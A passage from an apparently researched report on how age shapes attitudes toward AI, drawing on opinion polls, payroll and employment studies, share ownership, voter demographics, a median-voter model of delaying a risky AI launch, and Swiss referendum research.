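| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern about AI among the oldest group jumped in the year ChatGPT became widely known and has barely changed since, while concern among under-30s kept rising. The gap between the two groups was 12 points in 2021, 19 in 2023 and 4 in 2026. People aged 50 to 64 went from nearly the most concerned group to the least. Excitement has fallen from 25 to 11 per cent among under-30s and from 11 to 4 per cent among the oldest group.

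Growing older can't explain the rise among the under-30s, because the group is always aged 18 to 29. The arrival of a more worried generation can't explain most of it either, because only two of the group's twelve birth years changed between 2024 and 2026, or about a sixth of its members. For turnover alone to raise concern by 16 points, nearly everyone who joined would have to be more concerned than excited, and almost no one who left could have been. Most of the rise must therefore be a period effect that was stronger among the young than the old.

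Years of life left can't easily explain this change, because a typical 25-year-old had about as many years to lose in 2024 as in 2026. Self-interest of the kind in the models could explain it only if young people had come to think AI was more dangerous or closer. The poll question is about daily life, so it doesn't show whether they had, and respondents may have been thinking of anything from homework to electricity prices.

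### Pessimism and uncertainty

Gottfried and colleagues report that in February 2026, 48 per cent of under-30s and 35 per cent of over-65s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years. Similar shares expected a positive effect, at 14 per cent of the younger group and 15 per cent of the older. But 21 per cent of over-65s were unsure, compared with 8 per cent of under-30s, a 13-point difference as large as the gap in pessimism. If the unsure are excluded, 52 per cent of the younger group and 44 per cent of the older expected a negative effect, a gap of about 8 points.

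Gallup (2026) asked a different question and found the same pessimism among the young. In its survey, 47 per cent of adults under 30 believed that AI does more harm than good, compared with 39 per cent of all adults. The figure for under-30s had been 36 per cent a year earlier.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) helps explain these answers, which could be mistaken for fear of catastrophe. It reports two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each. The Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, asked about AI's likely effect on thirteen areas of life over ten years. The next table shows seven of them.

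| Area | Negative, 18–29 | Negative, 65 and over | Positive, 18–29 | Positive, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 67% | 35% | 13% | 18% |
| Household utility costs | 53% | 25% | 10% | 16% |
| Education and skills | 51% | 29% | 21% | 31% |
| Creative arts | 53% | 32% | 14% | 26% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 4% | 12% |
| Privacy | 72% | 64% | 6% | 6% |
| Medical research | 25% | 9% | 43% | 63% |

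Young and old people differ most about AI's effects on the environment and household bills, which have little to do with losing decades of life to an AI disaster. Young people are more pessimistic than older people on every topic in the table, including medicine, so their general view of AI may be influencing each answer. Fear of losing work also adds to their pessimism.

Medical research was the only one of the thirteen areas in which more people expected good than harm from AI, and older people were especially hopeful about it. That hope should make them want AI to advance quickly. But when Gottfried and colleagues asked how AI would affect respondents personally over the next twenty years, only 17 per cent of over-65s expected a positive effect, the lowest share of any age group, and 29 per cent were unsure. The two results come from different surveys, but one possible explanation is that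 many older people expect AI to produce cures, but too late to help them. An 80-year-old might also reasonably find it hard to answer a question about the next twenty years.

Hope for AI is weaker in health care than in research. In the March survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll, 48 per cent of people born between 1946 and 1964 thought AI would do more good than harm in health care, while 41 per cent thought it would do more harm than good. Among those who were 80 or older, 33 per cent expected more good and 35 per cent more harm, and nearly a third gave no opinion.

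### A question asked every day

The polls described so far were taken months or years apart, but *Support for AI Development* (Jason Jones, 2026) describes a survey that has run every day since April 2024. Jones is a sociologist at Stony Brook University, not the economist Charles Jones who modelled AI's acceptable risk. Each day, a program invites 11 new people, chosen at random from about 90,000 American members of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They get 30 cents for a survey of about two minutes. The main question is how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", on a seven-point scale that Jones scores from −3 to +3.

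By the end of May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. Average support was 0.99 in the first thirty days and 0.46 in the last thirty, so Americans on the site still leaned slightly in favour. Jones estimates that support rose until about April 2025 and then fell by roughly one point a year.

Support rose slightly with age, by 0.04 points per decade, so an 80-year-old would score about a quarter of a point higher than a 20-year-old. The gap between men and women was 0.67 points. Each additional point of self-rated willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with 0.20 points more support, the same as a fifty-year difference in age.

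However, the link between age and support changed over the course of the survey. Support fell faster among younger people, and the yearly decline was 0.092 points smaller for each extra decade of age. By this reference's own estimate, which assumes a steady change, each extra decade went with about 0.06 points less support when the survey began and about 0.14 points more by the end. Jason Jones also notes that older age was linked to higher support only late in the series. At the later rate, a 65-year-old would score more than half a point higher than a 25-year-old, which is close to the gap between men and women.

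This is the best polling evidence for the claim, because its older respondents became relatively friendlier to AI. But three-quarters of the respondents were between 25 and 54, and only 412, under 5 per cent, were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. Retired people who answer online surveys for 30 cents are also probably more comfortable with computers than others their age. Age and date together explain less than 2 per cent of the variation in individual answers.

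The question is also about whether AI development should continue, not how fast. Someone can want it to continue and still think it is going too fast, which presumably explains why average support stays above zero in a country where nearly two-thirds of adults say the pace is too fast. Jason Jones does raise the possibility that the benefits of automation will one day go mainly to older adults, and that old and young would then diverge much more sharply.

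### Pauses and extinction

In a 2018 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, whose question Jason Jones adapted, 41 per cent of Americans supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. Older Americans were then less supportive than younger ones. People's lifelong interest in medicine can hardly have reversed in eight years, so the change in the age pattern must come from what they have since heard, seen or experienced.

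In American polls from 2023, people over 65 were the age group most in favour of pausing AI development. Yet only 29 per cent of them were worried that AI might end the human race, compared with 62 per cent of under-30s.

Under the timing models, older Americans in 2023 had two reasons to prefer speed, because they had less time left and were less afraid of extinction. Yet they were the age group most in favor of a pause, so they must have had other reasons for supporting it. They may have been thinking of fraud, fake news or their grandchildren. Those who did not use AI and had not connected it with longer life may also have thought they would lose little from a pause.

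The extinction result fits the models better, but it is unclear why under-30s worried more, because worry depends on both how likely people think an event is and how bad they think it would be. Under-30s may have thought extinction more likely than older people did, or they may have thought it equally likely but minded more because they had longer to live. Only the second would be an effect of having more years at stake, and a question about worry can't distinguish between the two.

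*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second survey, published by Quinnipiac University Poll in September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty per cent wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. But more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing it on their own (33 per cent). A delay that gave researchers time to make AI controllable would do less to prevent human misuse than to prevent AI agents from causing harm on their own.

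### Rules for AI companies

Support for regulation is a rough proxy for support for slower AI development, because testing a system before release takes time and opponents of safety rules usually object that the rules slow innovation. If older people wanted faster development, they should support such rules less than younger people do.

The largest age differences on this subject appear in *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group. The group surveyed 1,007 likely voters online in June.

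| Share who favoured | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formal safety review before advanced AI is released | 44% | 69% | 66% | 74% |
| A government focus on helping companies develop AI quickly, rather than on safety review | 28% | 19% | 25% | 9% |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies show they can control it | 76% | 75% | 83% | 91% |
| A ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, rather than no regulation | 64% | 53% | 61% | 74% |
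| The same ban, rather than compulsory safety measures | 24% | 20% | 19% | 21% |

The over-65s are the most cautious on most rows and, by a wide margin, the least interested in speed. In the last two rows, which concern the same ban, three-quarters of the oldest voters chose the ban when the only alternative was no regulation. When the alternative was compulsory safety measures, only a fifth did, about the same share as in every other age group. Older voters in this poll wanted rules more than younger voters did, but they were no keener on stopping development.

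These differences may be smaller than they appear. Only 215 of the voters were under 35, so their figures could easily be off by seven points or more. Ninety per cent of the oldest group was white, compared with about half of the youngest, and white voters of all ages combined were more in favour of safety review than other voters. By this report's own rough calculation, the difference in racial makeup accounts for five or six of the 30 points between young and old in the first row.

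The youngest voters also gave less support to popular proposals that have little to do with speed. Among them, 51 per cent supported protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, compared with 78 per cent of the over-65s. For a guaranteed off switch on the most powerful systems, the figures were 74 and 94 per cent. Few young people are likely to have a considered objection to an off switch. Some were probably indifferent, and others may have clicked through the survey without much thought, though AIPI tried to reduce this problem by adjusting for attention checks.

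Surveys that recruit people at random, rather than from volunteer web panels, find almost no age difference in views on regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 74 per cent of under-30s and 70 per cent of over-65s said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the spring, the shares were 70 and 73 per cent. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent of those who gave an opinion thought the government was not doing enough, both among the youngest adults and among the over-80s. As a share of all respondents, the figures were 78 and 55 per cent, because 36 per cent of the over-80s gave no opinion.

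Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was strong in all seven countries and, on average across them, increased with age. The analysis compares people within the same country, so the result is unlikely merely to reflect older populations in the countries most in favour of regulation. It also adjusts for education, income and several attitudes to AI. The pattern could still be weaker or absent in some of the countries.

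The same survey included an experiment on what regulation should aim for. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Because these features varied at random, Lundgren and Tallberg could measure each one's effect on people's choices. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

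In their experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had the strongest preference for safety. The other main individual differences they examined were political outlook and social position. Their finding about age concerns general demand for regulation and does not show that older people would give up more innovation for safety.

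### Weighing cures against catastrophe

None of the questions described here asks people to choose between faster cures and a lower risk of catastrophe, so they don't show how that choice varies with age. The questions about medical research don't mention danger, and those about safety contrast it with innovation, red tape or competition with China. For example, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 American voters preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep the country ahead, but the question didn't ask whether they would accept slower progress on medical treatments.

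The difference matters because the claim about age depends on the possibility that AI will restore older people's health. An 80-year-old who has never considered this has no selfish reason to want AI soon, and would answer these questions much as her grandson does. If a pollster told her about it, she might change her answers, or she might not believe it.

Pollsters could use the timing models to ask people when to launch an AI that would cure ageing, either today with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone or in ten years with a 7 per cent risk. On self-interest alone, an 80-year-old should choose today and a 20-year-old should choose to wait. Asking half the respondents to think only of themselves, and the other half to answer as they would vote, would show how much of any age difference remains when people also consider others. Haggstrom expects most people to find questions of this kind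 absurd. If he is right, many would refuse to answer, and it would be useful to compare refusal rates by age.

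## Data on AI use and jobs by age

The grandmother and her grandson could also have opposed interests for a reason unrelated to how long each will live. He is about to look for his first job, and an employer may decide that AI can do it. She retired years ago and may profit from that decision if she owns shares. This conflict could arise even if AI never causes a catastrophe or produces a cure, and researchers can already look for it in data on work and money.

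### Heavy use and distrust

In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, Americans under 50 were much more likely than older people to use AI chatbots.

| Share who use chatbots | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At all, 2024 | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| At all, 2026 | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Daily, 2026 | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| For tasks at work, 2026 (employed people only) | 41% | 43% | 29% | 18% |

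The question changed slightly between the two years, but use clearly rose at every age. Most of the rise is a period effect, because people who had not used chatbots in 2024 started using them.

The youngest group was also the most likely to expect AI to harm them personally, at 37 per cent, compared with 28 to 30 per cent of older people. Gallup found a similar mood in 2026 among Generation Z, people born from about 1997 onwards. *Who gets left at the gate?* (Burns, 2026), an opinion article, reports Gallup's finding that 22 per cent were excited about AI, down 14 points in a year, while 42 per cent were anxious and 31 per cent angry. Among those with jobs, 48 per cent thought the risks of AI at work outweighed the benefits, up 11 points.

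Burns argues that young people keep using AI because opting out in a competitive job market feels like "unilateral disarmament". A graduate who uses a chatbot to send fifty job applications improves her chances, but if every graduate does the same, employers get more applications to sort through and nobody is better placed than before. Graduates therefore have reason to use AI and also to wish it had never arrived.

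Young people also use AI while they are still learning, when relying on it may harm them most. Burns cites a survey led by the Wharton business school in which 79 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 28 believed that AI makes people lazier. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about three in ten chatbot users under 30 said the tools hurt their creativity, compared with fewer than one in ten users over 65.

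Some of the apparent contradiction may arise because the under-30s who use chatbots and those who are worried about AI are partly different people. If 66 per cent use chatbots and 55 per cent are more concerned than excited about AI, as few as 21 per cent might be in both groups.

In Singapore, young adults distrust AI but don't use it more than older people do. AsiaOne's *Young adults under 35 report lowest AI adoption* (2026) describes a survey of 1,347 Singaporeans. Among those with jobs, 55 per cent of under-35s used generative AI at work at least weekly, compared with 69 per cent of people aged 35 to 54 and 64 per cent of those over 55. Almost 40 per cent of under-35s never used it in their private lives. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated its likely effect on thinking and reasoning at −0.75, while people over 35 gave positive scores. The gap in use may be exaggerated if the over-55s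 who answered a news site's survey were unusually keen on technology. Still, young people are the most negative group in both countries but use AI the most in only one, so heavy use is unlikely to be the main cause of their distrust.

### Expected and actual job losses

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked whether AI would lead to fewer or more jobs in the United States over the next twenty years. Among under-30s, 73 per cent expected fewer, up from 61 per cent in 2024, which brought them level with people aged 30 to 64. Over-65s were the least likely to expect fewer jobs, but 63 per cent did, up from 58 per cent.

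Far fewer young people say they have already lost a job to AI. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, conducted around the start of August. Three per cent said they had lost a job because their employer replaced them with AI, and another 24 per cent knew someone who had. These figures are compatible, because if 3 per cent of young people have lost a job this way, someone with nine acquaintances of the same age has about a 24 per cent chance of knowing at least one of them. A small number of losses can therefore worry many more people.

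These answers are rough evidence of what employers did, because people who lose a job rarely know the full reason. They also leave out anyone who was never hired. In the same poll, 78 per cent said it would be difficult to find a job. Yet 71 per cent were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier, which suggests people can get used to a tool while becoming more worried about its effects.

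### The payroll study

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing jobs for the young comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks the full-time employees of a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. It divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, measured by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Software development and customer service are among the most exposed occupations, and cleaning and manual labour are among the least.

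From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10 per cent. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall had been 15 per cent in July 2025. Workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations had no such shortfall, and their numbers grew by about 10 per cent.

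Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers already in exposed jobs have so far been no more likely than before to leave or lose them, but next year's graduates will have fewer openings to apply for. Base pay hardly changed, and total employment at the firms rose by about 6 per cent.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to separate jobs in which users mostly hand over whole tasks from jobs in which they mostly work alongside it. Employment among young workers fell in jobs where users handed over tasks. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in jobs where users worked alongside the chatbot. This may be because AI is good at what textbooks and manuals teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job.

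The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. Three of their own checks justify this caution:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. Some of the decline may therefore reflect a weak market for graduates in general, although AI could itself be weakening that market.
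- Young people's employment in exposed jobs grew unusually fast early in the pandemic and then fell back. It had returned to its earlier relative level by late 2022, so a return to normal cannot explain the fall since then.
- Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services and disagreed most on education, health and public administration.

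ADP's clients also include few very small firms. If young people found similar work at start-ups instead, the payroll study would miss them.

### Other explanations

Several things besides AI made employers more reluctant to hire beginners. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, lists higher interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic, and remote work, which makes it harder to train new staff. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The brief cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those two dates. One of them, Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, calls the AI explanation flawed.

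Interest rates are a weak explanation for the later years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same 18-point gap after adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the gap kept widening after rates fell. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only to about 15 points.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public employment records to compare 22- to 24-year-olds with people aged 35 to 44, both in industries exposed to generative AI and in other industries. By late 2025, young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 per cent relative to the other groups. The same calculation shows a fall of about 15 per cent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and about 18 per cent for the 2008–2009 recession, both long before chatbots. Beginners in these industries evidently suffer whenever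 employers cut back, so the pattern alone does not show that AI caused the recent fall.

In the earlier recessions, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, but since 2022 their employment has held steady or grown. In periods without a recession, declines this large among young workers were also far outside the normal range.

Meng and Chen also examined a monthly household survey up to September 2026. The relative decline was about 2 per cent until June 2025 and about 12 per cent after that. The timing fits the spread of more capable AI better than it fits interest rates. However, the later figure shrinks to about 2 per cent if every combination of occupation and state counts equally, regardless of how many people work in it.

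Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark in late 2024 and matched their answers with official records of pay and hours. Young workers' employment in these occupations had fallen there too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. The average effects on chatbot users' pay and hours were close to zero, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent.

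This is good evidence that chatbots had not replaced many young Danish workers by the end of 2024. It does not cover the two years since, when AI became much better at doing whole tasks alone. Firms that have not adopted AI may also stop hiring beginners because they expect to need fewer of them soon.

Broader unemployment figures show little sign of an effect from AI. According to the Stanford brief, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points between 2022 and 2026 among workers in the most exposed occupations, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had also risen among young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to have exposed jobs.

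Young people in occupations exposed to AI have probably lost ground in the United States, though by less than 19 per cent across the whole economy. How much AI contributed is unknown. It probably contributed little before 2024, but has become a more plausible cause since then.

### Who owns the gains

If AI makes companies more profitable by cutting their wage bills, the gains go first to shareholders, who are mostly older. Federal Reserve figures show that households headed by someone aged 55 or over own more than two-thirds of American households' shares and mutual funds. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, about half of households headed by someone under 35 had a retirement account, roughly the same share as households headed by someone aged 65 to 74. Among those with an account, the median balance was about $19,000 for the younger households and about $200,000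 for the older ones.

About half of older households therefore have no such account, and the richest tenth of all households own more than four-fifths of the shares. A typical retired person gains much less from a stock market boom than the figures for the whole age group suggest.

The grandson's main asset is his future pay, so AI's effect on wages over the next few decades matters much more to him than who owns shares today. If he can expect to earn $50,000 a year for 40 years, that is worth $2 million before discounting. A 2 per cent pay cut would cost him $40,000, about ten times what he would gain from a 20 per cent rise in share prices if he had $19,000 invested. If AI eventually raised wages by even a few per cent, he would gain far more than his grandmother could from her savings.

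### Pensions and taxes

Retired people also depend on other people's jobs, because taxes on current workers' pay finance most public pensions. In the United States, a retired person's benefits rise with consumer prices, so a boom in wages would not increase them. In Britain, the state pension rises each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent, so a boom in wages would increase it.

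Large job losses would threaten both systems. The American system's main tax is on pay, not profits, so if AI shifted income from workers to shareholders, its revenue could fall even while the economy grew. Official projections already show the reserves for retirement benefits running out in the early 2030s, after which the system could pay only about three-quarters of what it owes unless Congress found more money. Retired people without shares therefore have good reason to want young people to have jobs.

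The losses measured so far are too small to matter much to pensions. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among these exposed young workers equals about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample, and a smaller share of wages, because beginners earn less than average (this reference's own calculation). If AI began to replace experienced workers as well, the cost to pensions would be much greater.

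### How much of young people's concern is about jobs

Young people's fears about jobs and their general concern about AI have both grown over the same period. The next table compares how answers to Pew Research Center's two questions changed between 2024 and 2026.

| Age | Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | More concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
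| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |
| 65 and over | +5 points | No change |

Concern rose more in the age groups where expected job losses rose more. This could be a coincidence, since there are only four groups and the sampling errors are several points. A generally darker view of AI could also have changed both answers. But young people also seem to act on their fears about work. The Economic Innovation Group cites a poll in which 42 per cent of American bachelor's degree students had reconsidered their choice of degree because of AI.

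Worry about jobs cannot fully explain why young and old differ over AI. People aged 50 to 64 are about as likely as the young to expect job losses, yet they have become less concerned about AI. In the American survey of thirteen areas of life, young and old differed most over AI's effects on the environment and household bills. In Singapore, the young were especially pessimistic about its effects on art and people's ability to think.

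Worry about jobs probably explains more of the recent rise in young people's general concern about AI than fear of catastrophe or views about medicine. Worries about learning, creative work and the environment probably contributed too. Most under-30s were already worried about extinction in 2023, before most of the rise. That worry could still have contributed, since no survey described here has tracked it by age since then. Medicine is an unlikely cause because more young people expect AI to help medical research than to harm it.

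If young people worry because they are at the start of their careers, their worry is an age effect, and today's 22-year-olds will worry less once they are established. If a bad start leaves them permanently poorer or more suspicious of AI, the result is a cohort effect that will last into middle age. Either could add to the period effect behind most of the rise in concern since 2024. Surveys in the early 2030s could help separate age from cohort effects by showing whether concern has stayed with the under-30s or moved up in age with the people who are under 30 now.

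Young people who fear for their jobs have a different reason to want delay from the one in the timing models. The payroll study found little or no gap for workers over 30, so a 20-year-old might need only about ten years to get past the ages most at risk, provided that AI still spared experienced workers by then. Someone who is now ten would then face the same problem. A pause in developing more powerful AI might not help the 20-year-old, because employers could keep using existing systems. To protect his first job, he would need limits on how employers use AI, and his grandmother could support those limits without waiting longer for a cure.

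## Studies of ageing electorates and what they choose

Governments would have to impose any limits on how employers use AI and any official pause in its development. Voters are older on average than the population as a whole. If older people want AI sooner, elections might speed it up.

### How old voters and lawmakers are

The table gives the median age of each group, the age that splits it into a younger and an older half. The figures are this report's estimates from official population and turnout statistics. The American voters are those in the November 2026 midterm elections, and the Japanese voters are those in the 2021 general election.

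| Group | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including children | 39 | 49 |
| People eligible to vote | 48 | 54 |
| People who voted | 55 | 58 |

Americans are about ten years younger than the Japanese, but American midterm voters are only about three years younger than Japanese voters. Low turnout among young Americans accounts for much of the narrower gap between voters. *49 Million Young People Will Be Eligible to Vote* (Stetkiewicz and Searles, 2026) gives the number of eligible Americans aged 18 to 29, who make up about a fifth of all eligible voters. They cast only a tenth of the votes, according to early figures in *The Youth Vote in 2026* (2026) by CIRCLE, a research centre at Tufts University.

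Turnout among under-30s was nonetheless the second highest in a midterm for thirty years, at 27 per cent, according to Fortune's *Gen Z voters broke for Democrats 66% to 31% in the midterms* (2026). Together, these figures imply that a little over 60 per cent of eligible people aged 30 and over voted. The gap is not new. The political scientist David Hopkins, quoted in Political Wire's *The ‘Almost Young’ May Decide This Election* (2026), puts turnout in the 2022 midterms at 26 per cent for under-30s and 64 per cent for over-60s.

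More people of every age vote in presidential elections. In 2024, 65.3 per cent of voting-age citizens voted, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available* (2025). USAFacts' *How many Americans voted in 2024?* gives 74.7 per cent for people aged 65 and over. Turnout dips slightly at the oldest ages. In 2020 it was 73 per cent among people aged 65 to 74 and 70.1 per cent among those over 75, according to *Generations*, a journal on ageing.

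Members of the US Congress are older still, with a median age of about 57 in the House of Representatives and nearly 65 in the Senate when they took their seats in January 2025. Members of Japan's lower house, by contrast, are in their mid-fifties on average, a little younger than the people who elect them.

### The voter in the middle

Political scientists often use the median-voter model to predict what an electorate will choose. Suppose five people vote on how long to delay AI, and their preferred delays are 0, 3, 7, 12 and 20 years. A 7-year delay beats any shorter one because the people who want 7, 12 and 20 years vote for it. It also beats any longer one because the people who want 0, 3 and 7 years vote for it. The median voter therefore gets the delay they want, however extreme the others' preferences are.

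If preferred delay falls steadily with age, the person of median age also has the median preferred delay. The next table applies this to the timing models' main example, in which the risk falls by a tenth each year. The delays are this reference's own calculations from American death rates.

| Who votes | Median age | Delay if the risk today is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
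| Every resident, including children | 39 | 6 years | 14 years | 19 years |
| Everyone eligible | 48 | 2–3 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| Those who voted in 2026 | 55 | None | 7 years | 13 years |

With a 20 per cent risk, excluding children and non-citizen adults from the electorate shortens the delay the median voter wants by about four years, and unequal turnout shortens it by another three. Low turnout among under-30s explains only part of the turnout effect. If they had voted at the same rate as everyone else, the median voter would have been about 52 and would have wanted to wait about eight and a half years. The rest of the effect comes from people in their thirties and forties, who also vote less than older people.

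The voters of 2026 would not have chosen to launch at once unless the risk was small. At a 20 per cent risk, only people in their mid-seventies and over would want no delay, and they cast only about one vote in seven. Voters' beliefs about the risk matter as much as their ages. Raising the risk from 20 to 50 per cent adds six years to the delay actual voters would choose, nearly as much as letting every resident vote.

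An older electorate does not necessarily have more reason to hurry, either. At Japanese death rates, which are well below American ones in late middle age, a 58-year-old should want to wait about eight years in the 20 per cent case. That is slightly longer than the wait for the median American voter, who is three years younger.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Everyone, including children or whoever votes on their behalf, must vote purely out of self-interest and agree about the risk. The vote must be only about the delay, and the government must be able to enforce the result, including against developers abroad.

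The model also requires each voter to like a delay less the further it is from their favourite. That fails if people expect safety progress to come in a burst. Suppose the risk from launching will stay at 20 per cent for five years and then halve in each of the next two. A 50-year-old has an 80 per cent chance of living to see a safe launch if it happens today, 79 per cent if it happens in four years and 92 per cent if it happens in seven. He would rather launch today or in seven years than in four. When enough voters have preferences like this, there may be no option that beats all the others, and the result can depend on the order of the votes.

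### Older voters and school budgets

Economists' classic test of whether older people vote for their own interests is school spending, because retired people help pay for schools that neither they nor their children still attend. *Demographic Structure and the Political Economy of Public Education* (Poterba, 1997) compared American states between 1960 and 1990 to see whether spending changed as their populations aged. A 1 per cent rise in the share of older residents went with a fall of about a quarter of 1 per cent in spending per child. At that rate, a state whose older share grew from 10 to 15 per cent of the population would spend about 10 per cent less on each child.

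Later studies of smaller areas found that an older population had a much smaller effect on school spending. Ladd and Murray (2001) used counties instead of states in *Intergenerational Conflict Reconsidered* and found an effect close to zero. Harris, Evans and Schwab (2001) followed school districts in *Education Spending in an Aging America* and found only a modest negative effect on district spending.

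One explanation is that good local schools raise house prices, so a retired homeowner can profit from a school tax in her own district but not from state money for schools a hundred miles away. Weak effects are therefore not proof of generosity, and may show only that older people's interests depend on more than whether they use the schools.

Differences among older people provide better evidence of generosity. In Poterba's study, spending fell most where the older residents and the schoolchildren belonged to different racial groups. House prices can't easily explain that pattern. In *Gray Peril or Loyal Support?*, Berkman and Plutzer (2004) found that spending was higher in places with more long-standing older residents and lower in places with more older newcomers. Both results suggest that older people pay more willingly for children they feel connected to.

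Using Norwegian surveys, Rattsø and Sørensen (2010), in *Grey power and public budgets*, found that family ties made older people more willing to support spending on children, but did not make younger people more willing to support spending on older people. Bostrom expects concern for grandchildren and concern for grandparents to roughly cancel out. If attitudes to AI resemble attitudes to public budgets, the two would not cancel out, and family ties would make families more cautious overall.

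An AI catastrophe would also affect everyone's grandchildren, including those of older newcomers with no ties to the local school. Support for schools is therefore a hard test of older people's concern for the young, and older people may show more of it when the issue is AI.

### Three hundred Swiss referendums

Switzerland offers a wider test, because its citizens vote on national policies several times a year. In *The Generation Gap in Direct Democracy*, Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Mueller (2019) used surveys taken after all 305 federal referendums from 1981 to 2017, covering about 178,000 individual votes. They coded which side of each question favoured the young, the environment, liberal positions or redistribution.

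Age made the most difference where a policy's benefits depend on a person's stage of life. On these policies, the chance of backing the side that favours the young fell by more than 15 percentage points over a voting lifetime. Much of the drop came around age 60, in votes on unemployment benefits and the retirement age, which no longer matter to people who have stopped working. 80-year-olds were about 10 points less likely than 20-year-olds to vote for environmental protection. The age gap on questions that divide liberals and conservatives was about 6 points.

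To separate age from cohort effects, Ahlfeldt and colleagues ranked the generations from left to right within each period and then followed each generation's rank as it aged. This removes ordinary period effects, because an event that moves every generation equally leaves the ranks unchanged. A generation climbed 0.62 ranks towards the right for each year of age, compared with the one rank it would have climbed if ageing alone determined the order. After adjusting for age, people born in the late 1930s were further to the right than people born in the late 1950s by the equivalent of 32 years of ageing.

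Ranking generations, however, exaggerates how much individual votes change, because even generations that nearly agree can be ranked. Ahlfeldt and colleagues estimate that a year of ageing lowers the chance of a left-wing vote by only 0.13 percentage points, or about 8 points over sixty years. The method would also be less reliable for an event that affects the young more than the old, such as whatever has made young Americans more worried about AI since 2024.

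Small differences can still decide close votes. According to the 2019 paper's calculations, five of the more than one hundred Swiss referendums since 2004 would have gone the other way if the population had been as young as it was in 1981.

Older people might vote this way out of self-interest or because they are used to things as they are. In the published version, *The generation gap in direct democracy* (2022), Ahlfeldt and colleagues conclude that self-interest fits better. If habit were the cause, people should become more opposed to change of every kind as they age, and the 2019 analysis found only weak signs of that. But about four in five votes on questions about the young and the environment were either both for change and left-wing or neither, so habit and self-interest are hard to tell apart on the questions most relevant here.

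### Is a pause an investment, or is AI?

The self-interest explanation comes from a model by Messner and Polborn (2004), which treats a reform as an investment. The costs come first and the benefits arrive over many years, so people with fewer years left have less reason to vote for it. In *Direct democracy and intergenerational conflicts in ageing societies*, Ahlfeldt, Maenning and Steenbeck (2019) found a pattern consistent with this in a referendum on Stuttgart 21, a very expensive German railway project: support fell with age. They also reviewed other referendums on projects with early costs and late benefits, and found that support usually fell with age in those too.

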